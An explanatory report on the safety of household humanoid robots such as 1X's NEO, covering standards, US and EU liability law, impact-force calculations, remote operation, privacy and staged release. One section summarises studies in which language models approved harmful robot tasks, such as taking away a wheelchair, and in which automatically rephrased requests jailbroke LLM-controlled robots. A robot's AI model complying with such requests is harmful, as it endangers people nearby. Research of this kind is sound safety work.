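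Researchers cannot ethically fill the gap by repeating the Mainz experiment on toddlers, because it would mean deliberately hurting them. They can instead use crash-test dummies, accident records and measuring devices built to children's dimensions. Appliance testers already use probes the size of a child's finger to check whether a child could reach dangerous parts.

### Which safety standards cover a household robot

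ISO's planned standard for balancing robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies only to industrial sites and refers readers to ISO 13482 for household robots.

| Standard | Status | Relevance to a household humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 (2025) | Published | Excludes household products |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Excludes household use |
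| ISO 13482 | First edition from 2014; second edition a final draft in June 2026 | Covers robots for personal use |
| UL 3300 | Published | Covers robots near consumers, with an emphasis on commercial spaces |
| IEC 63682 | Draft, listed in January 2026 | Specific to robots for household and similar use |
| IEC 62849 | New European edition in January 2026 | Tests performance, not safety |

ISO 13482 comes closest to a safety standard for home robots. Its first edition, published in 2014, covered "personal care robots". BSI attributes the revision to the market, which has since grown and split into many types of robot, each with its own hazards. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the second edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition was still current at that point.

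*Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the text that ISO members voted on in late 2024, shows what the revision is likely to contain. It covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots for personal and professional service, outside industry and medicine. Its safety requirements apply to the manufacturer and the supplier, since a home has no integrator.

For most hazards, the draft follows the same order as a factory risk assessment, beginning with a safer design. Three groups of clauses matter particularly for a humanoid:

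- **Balance.** Separate clauses deal with instability while travelling, while carrying a load and after a collision. Another covers power failure.
- **Decisions and contact.** The draft has requirements for autonomous decisions, for physical contact during interaction, and for making people aware of the robot.
- **Control and data.** New clauses cover cybersecurity and privacy. Others deal with several people commanding one robot and with unauthorised use.

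A binding annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. The draft does not apply to toys or to robots that travel faster than 20 km/h. It mainly covers human safety, so it offers little protection for pets.

UL 3300 developed separately in North America, where UL (2020) issued the first version as a set of test requirements covering movement, fire, electric shock, outside interference, types of user and surroundings. The current standard, UL's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), includes commercial service robots that run without a trained person nearby. UL Standards & Engagement's *UL 3300 Helps Account for the Safety of People With Disabilities* (2025) describes the standard as covering robots used by or near ordinary consumers, but the examples it gives are restaurants, grocery shops and banks.

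Tally, a wheeled robot that scans shop shelves, was the first public-facing robot that UL Solutions certified to UL 3300, according to IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*. The evaluation covered fire, electric shock and safe autonomous movement. Tally does not pick up knives or fall on people, so its certificate sets little precedent for a humanoid. But makers of household humanoids can apply to UL Solutions, which offers certification to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482, according to its *Consumer and Commercial Robots*.

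BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) lists a more specific standard, still in draft, that sets particular safety requirements for such robots. It is separate from IEC 62849, which iTeh Standards' *January 2026* (2026) describes as a set of performance tests for household robots up to 1.75 m tall. A high score for avoiding obstacles in those tests would not mean that the robot had met any safety requirement.

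### Consumer law in the United States

No US agency approves a household robot before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator for household goods, relies heavily on voluntary standards. It can write a binding rule if a voluntary standard does not adequately reduce a risk or if too few firms follow the standard.

The Commission has followed UL 3300 from early on. Two of its staff attended a two-day meeting where a task group decided which robots on a list the standard should cover (Dayal, 2021, *CPSC Staff Meeting Log*).

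The main legal duties begin when something goes wrong. Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a manufacturer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately, which the agency takes to mean within 24 hours. The CPSC can then seek a recall. U.S. law requires independent testing before sale for products meant mainly for children aged 12 or under, but this does not cover a laundry-folding robot, even in a home with a toddler.

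Injured people can also sue under state product liability law. A lawsuit can compensate a family and may push a manufacturer towards a safer design, but only after someone has been hurt.

### Product safety and liability in the European Union

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe. When assessing safety, manufacturers must consider vulnerable users such as children, older people and people with disabilities, as well as cybersecurity and any functions that learn. They must also report serious accidents. More specific EU laws take precedence for the risks they cover.

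It is unclear which specific EU law covers a humanoid that does chores. The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a robot with Wi-Fi is radio equipment. But the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex linking the standard to the Machinery Regulation, which suggests its drafters expected at least some service robots to count as machinery.

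Machinery with a self-evolving safety system needs an outside assessment. That requirement would not apply to a home robot if it counted as an appliance, although the people around it are more vulnerable than factory workers. Radio equipment law is broader than ISO's draft in one respect, because it protects domestic animals and property as well as people.

The rules on compensation change on 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to apply Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products. It covers products that go on the market after that date and replaces a directive from 1985. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The new directive makes several changes that matter for robots:

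- Software counts as a product, including AI systems.
- The manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from updates under its control, or from a failure to supply updates needed for safety.
- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they presume that the product was defective.
- Courts can also presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.
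- Damage can include medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of personal data files.

If an update makes a robot grip harder and the robot breaks a child's wrist eight months after purchase, the manufacturer could not defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it was sold. The family could ask the court for the robot's logs, which the family could hardly obtain or interpret on its own.

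The directive still sets no limit on how hard a robot may grip a child. A court has to decide what safety the public was entitled to expect, and a recognised standard with limits for children would make that decision much easier.

### What is on sale at the end of 2026

The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from 1X, a company that started in Norway in 2014 and builds the robot in Hayward, California. It costs $20,000 to buy or $499 a month to rent. Orders opened in October 2025, and the first year's production sold out within five days, according to The Robot Report.

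Companies have sold home robots faster than they have delivered them. In spring 2026, 1X's factory was supplying robots for the company's own research and internal home tests. heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* reported that 1X planned to reach its first private customers by the end of the year. In October, the Russian magazine Computerra reported that NEO was on sale but depended on an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. It is unclear how many paying households have one.

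1X's *NEO* lists the robot's specifications, which the next table converts to metric units.

| Specification | Value | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | 1.68 m, 30 kg | Average humanoid: 1.63 m, 66 kg |
| Walking speed | 1.4 m/s | About the pace of an adult pedestrian |
| Top running speed | 6.2 m/s (22 km/h) | The ISO 13482 draft excludes robots faster than 20 km/h |
| Top hand speed | 8.0 m/s | Typical tool speed of a UR5e cobot: 1 m/s |
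| Load the robot can carry | 25 kg | Nearly doubles its total weight |
| Load the robot can lift | 70 kg | More than twice its own weight |
| Head injury criterion | Below 250 | US limit for adult crash-test dummies: 700 |

1X also describes the robot as free of pinch points and wrapped in a soft polymer lattice. It lists no safety certificate in either the original or the later version of the specifications.

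Companies are taking different approaches to home robots. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* mentions a household robot that SwitchBot announced at a trade fair in January 2026 as the most affordable of its kind. That robot and a two-armed home robot that LG showed at the same fair both roll on wheeled bases, so neither depends on legs to stay upright. In October 2025, Figure introduced a humanoid for the home with a soft textile covering.

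### How far softness and low weight help

NEO's low weight is the most convincing part of 1X's safety case. Before production began, The Robot Report listed NEO's planned weight as 25 kg, compared with 35 kg for the Unitree G1, 57 kg for Tesla's second-generation Optimus and 70 kg for Figure 02. At its final weight of 30 kg, NEO releases about 250 joules if it topples over, less than half as much as an average humanoid and about a fifth as much as Digit 5.

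Low gear ratios in the joints also help. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives ratios of roughly 5:1 to 15:1 for the hand. These multiply the rotor's inertia by only 25 to 225, compared with 10,000 for the 100:1 gears of many robot arms, so the fingers give way when something hits them, such as a closing drawer.

These features don't by themselves bring NEO within the industrial contact limits. If it walked into a standing adult's chest with all 30 kg acting as one rigid mass, the ISO/TS 15066 formula would permit a speed of 0.43 m/s. At its full walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the padding would have to compress by about 11 cm to keep the force within 280 N. A real robot bends at the waist and knees, which lowers the force, but the size of the reduction has to be measured.

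The hand specification raises a similar problem. The hand can reach 8 m/s, and at that speed a hard object with an effective mass above about 50 g would hit an adult's chest with a force of more than 280 N. The hand may move more slowly near people, so the important safety feature would be a reliable speed limit, which 1X does not list.

The head injury criterion (HIC) comes from car crash tests. It combines how strongly the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts:

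HIC = (t₂ − t₁) × a^2.5

Here a is the average acceleration between times t₁ and t₂, in multiples of gravity, and the tester picks the interval that gives the highest result. A steady 49 g for 15 milliseconds gives a HIC of about 250. Accelerating a 4.5 kg adult head that fast takes roughly 2,150 N, more than 16 times the 130 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for lasting pressure on the forehead. So although a HIC below 250 indicates a low risk of severe head injury, the blow can still hurt and fail to meet the robot standards.

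Children's heads tolerate less than adults'. The US car safety standard limits HIC over 15 milliseconds to 700 for adults and six-year-olds, 570 for three-year-olds and 390 for one-year-olds. NEO's figure is below all of these, but a lighter head accelerates faster in the same collision. If the heads are equally stiff, the two-mass model gives an infant's 2.6 kg head a HIC 1.5 times the adult value when the striking part is very heavy, and about three times the adult value when it weighs 1.5 kg. A robot that scored 250 on an adult dummy could therefore score between about 375 and 735 on an infant. An infant's softer skull would change the result, so only a test with a child dummy can show the actual value.

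1X does not state which dummy, which part of the robot or what speed its figure refers to, so a buyer cannot compare the figure with another robot's.

The claim that the body has no pinch points also covers only the robot itself. A robot with fully covered joints can still close a door on a child's hand or press the hand against a worktop. According to 1X, a finger can push with up to 45 N. Four fingers each pressing that hard would exert 180 N in total, more than the 140 N allowed for lasting contact with an adult's hand.

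Softness does nothing about what the robot carries. NEO's arm can hold 8 kg, which is enough for a large pot of boiling water.

### Remote operators and privacy

NEO does some things by itself, such as opening a door. For chores it hasn't learned, owners can schedule "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee guides the robot remotely. According to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*, US-based operators were to do most of the tasks at launch, and a Wall Street Journal reporter who tried the robot saw it do nothing autonomously. Merritt (2026) writes in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it moves slowly and still needs help. According to OODA Loop, 1X has not specified which functions will work without a person.

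A remote operator can make the robot safer by recognising what software may miss, such as a toddler hiding behind a curtain. But the operator sees only what the cameras show, and the video and commands take time to travel. If the transmission delay and the operator's reaction time add up to one second, a robot walking at 1.4 m/s covers 1.4 m before it begins to stop. The robot therefore needs its own protective stop, and it has to remain safe when the Wi-Fi fails.

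The owner can also steer NEO from anywhere with an app and a headset. A factory would train anyone who controlled a robot remotely, but in a home, an untrained teenager might steer it from school while a younger sibling is in the room with it.

Remote operation also lets strangers see into the home. The Robot Report lists two protections, zones the robot will not enter and an option to blur people's faces. Blurring faces hides who someone is, but not what they are doing or what is on the table. The owner decides whether to use it, but visitors, children and cleaners are on camera too.

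No-go zones set for privacy could also improve physical safety, for instance at the top of a staircase. But they are not a safety function, because a robot that loses track of where it is may walk into the zone. A stairwell therefore also needs a gate or a sensor that detects the edge.

Liability is less clear when a person controls the robot. If the robot drops a pan on someone, the cause may be the operator's error rather than a product defect, and the victim might have to prove negligence. The new EU directive covers digital services that a product needs to work, but courts will have to decide whether that includes a human operator.

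### Security flaws and unsafe requests

In 2024, attackers took control of Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in homes in several US cities and shouted abuse through the speakers, Australia's ABC News reported. A hijacked vacuum cleaner can frighten people and invade their privacy, but a hijacked robot with arms could also injure them.

Security researchers have found similar weaknesses in walking robots. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of several Unitree models, including the G1. Anyone within radio range could take full control of a robot, and a compromised robot could attack other robots nearby. Sárosi found that studies of humanoid safety cover cybersecurity less often than physical safety.

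In the European Union, security rules for connected radio equipment have applied since August 2025. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities and provide security updates, with most of its duties applying from December 2027. Factories have staff to install updates, but a home robot remains exposed if its owner doesn't install them.

A robot can also do harm because somebody asks it to. NEO uses a built-in large language model to talk with its owner, and a related model that processes images and language to carry out chores. Two studies examined how such models handle unsafe requests:

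- Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked language models to judge whether a robot should carry out various tasks. Every model approved at least one that could cause serious harm. Several accepted taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane.
- Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, used software to rephrase harmful requests until the robot complied. The method worked on a driving simulator, a wheeled research vehicle and a commercial robot dog, in some tests every time.

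Hundt and colleagues tested judgements in text, not robots in action, and both studies used models that are now outdated. Newer models may refuse more of these requests. But deciding when to refuse is harder for a robot than for a chatbot, because the same words can be harmless or dangerous depending on the scene. For example, "Move that chair out of the way" is usually a harmless request, but it is dangerous if the chair is a wheelchair and its user is about to sit down.

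A separate safety controller can cap the robot's speed and grip force whatever the language model commands, as it can with other learned software. These limits would not stop the robot from stealing a wheelchair, which takes little force, so the model's judgement still matters.

### Industry first or home first

In a Bloomberg article that Claims Journal reprinted, Agility's chief business officer said that "the path to getting to the home is through industry". On this view, a home robot must be able to work close to people, and a company can learn how to achieve this in workplaces where trained adults, supervisors and barriers limit the consequences of a mistake. Industrial customers also pay for the work and have staff to report problems.

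Robot makers that start with the home argue that robots learn the wrong things in factories. According to Contrary Research, an investor's research service, 1X believes homes are the best place to train general-purpose robots because no two homes are alike and the things in them keep changing. Each robot would gather data that improves all the others. 1X also argues that a robot that learns by touching things around people has to be gentle by design.

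| | Industry first | Home first |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the early risk | Trained adults whom an employer must protect | Families and their visitors |
| What the robot learns | A few tasks, repeated many times | Many tasks in varied rooms |
| Typical machine | Heavy and strong, behind barriers at first | Light and soft, moving slowly |
| Main weakness | The factory robot may be unsuitable for a home | Serious errors may first appear near children |

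Both arguments have a gap. Digit 5 weighs 129 kg, more than four times as much as NEO, and would be dangerous in a hallway even if it had worked safely in a warehouse. If Agility built a lighter model for homes, much of Digit 5's safety record wouldn't apply to it. Companies that start in homes gather a lot of their early experience while a person is steering the robot. That experience trains the software to do chores, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe on its own.

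The two strategies also overlap. *1X struck a deal to send its 'home' humanoids to factories* reports that 1X has agreed to supply NEO to factories and warehouses too. That could combine the advantages of both, because some units of the same light robot would build a track record among trained adults while others learned about homes. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* reports that helping older or disabled people is a later goal for 1X, so the company does not plan to start with the most vulnerable users.

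### What a factory record transfers

Factory experience is better evidence for some aspects of a home robot's safety than for others. If the machine is unchanged, its factory hours are good evidence of how reliable its motors are, but very weak evidence of how safely it will behave around children.

| Evidence from the factory | How well it transfers | What differs at home |
|---|---|---|
| Life of motors, joints and batteries | Well | Steam, pet hair, spilled drinks and rough handling |
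| Reliability of the command to stop | Well | Nobody tests the function each morning |
| Staying upright during a stop | Partly | Rugs, wet tiles, thresholds and stairs |
| Detecting people | Poorly | Crawling, lying, small or partly hidden people |
| Safe contact forces | Poorly | Children, frail people and animals |
| Handling of incidents | Well, if the company has kept good records | Owners may not notice or report a near miss |
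| Behaviour of people near the robot | Hardly at all | Untrained residents who play with it or lean on it |

Incident handling may be the most valuable item in the table. A company that has investigated falls at a warehouse, found the cause and sent a correction to every robot can do the same for homes, and it already knows how to stop a whole fleet. A company that starts in homes has to learn both while families are living with its robots.

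Evidence that a robot is safe depends on the number of places it has worked in as well as the number of hours. Ten hours in each of a hundred different homes is much stronger evidence than a thousand hours in one flat. Agility's 65,000 hours come from nine facilities. Even if none of the nine had a serious problem and they were a random sample, up to 28% of similar facilities could still have one, at 95% confidence. To bring that bound below 1%, a company would need about 300 sites without a serious problem.

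### What a staged release could require

A company could widen access in steps and set in advance what it has to show before each one. Neither ISO 13482 nor consumer law prescribes such a sequence, so the next table shows only one possibility.

| Stage | People and place | Limits on the robot | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test flats with staff and child-sized dummies | None beyond the design limits | Measured blows and falls, and detection trials with crawling and lying figures |
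| 2 | Volunteers' homes, with the robot working in empty rooms | No stairs, hot liquids or blades | About 300 varied homes without a serious incident, and a published rate of falls |
| 3 | The same homes, with trained adults present | Reduced speed and grip force | Records of every contact, late stop and remote intervention |
| 4 | Homes with children, frail people or pets | Limits set for the most vulnerable person present | Review of the incidents by an independent body |

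In the second stage, the robot stops or sits down when a person walks into the room. The company can then count how often the robot fails to notice someone while it is carrying nothing hot or sharp. To find these failures, the company would need a separate camera or the resident's own reports.

The volunteers would have to be varied. People who pay $20,000 for a new kind of machine probably have larger, less crowded homes than average, so a company would also have to lend robots to families in small flats. Everyone in the household should agree to take part, and a parent would have to decide for a child.

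Remote operators could supervise the early stages if the company counts supervised and unsupervised hours separately. The company would also need a rule for updates. For example, it could move the robot back a stage after any change to detection or balance until the robot passes the relevant tests again.

Rules for pausing home robots matter as much as rules for continuing to use them. A company could commit to pausing every robot after a serious injury until it finds the cause, and to sharing its incident data, including near misses and falls that hurt nobody, with a regulator or an insurer.
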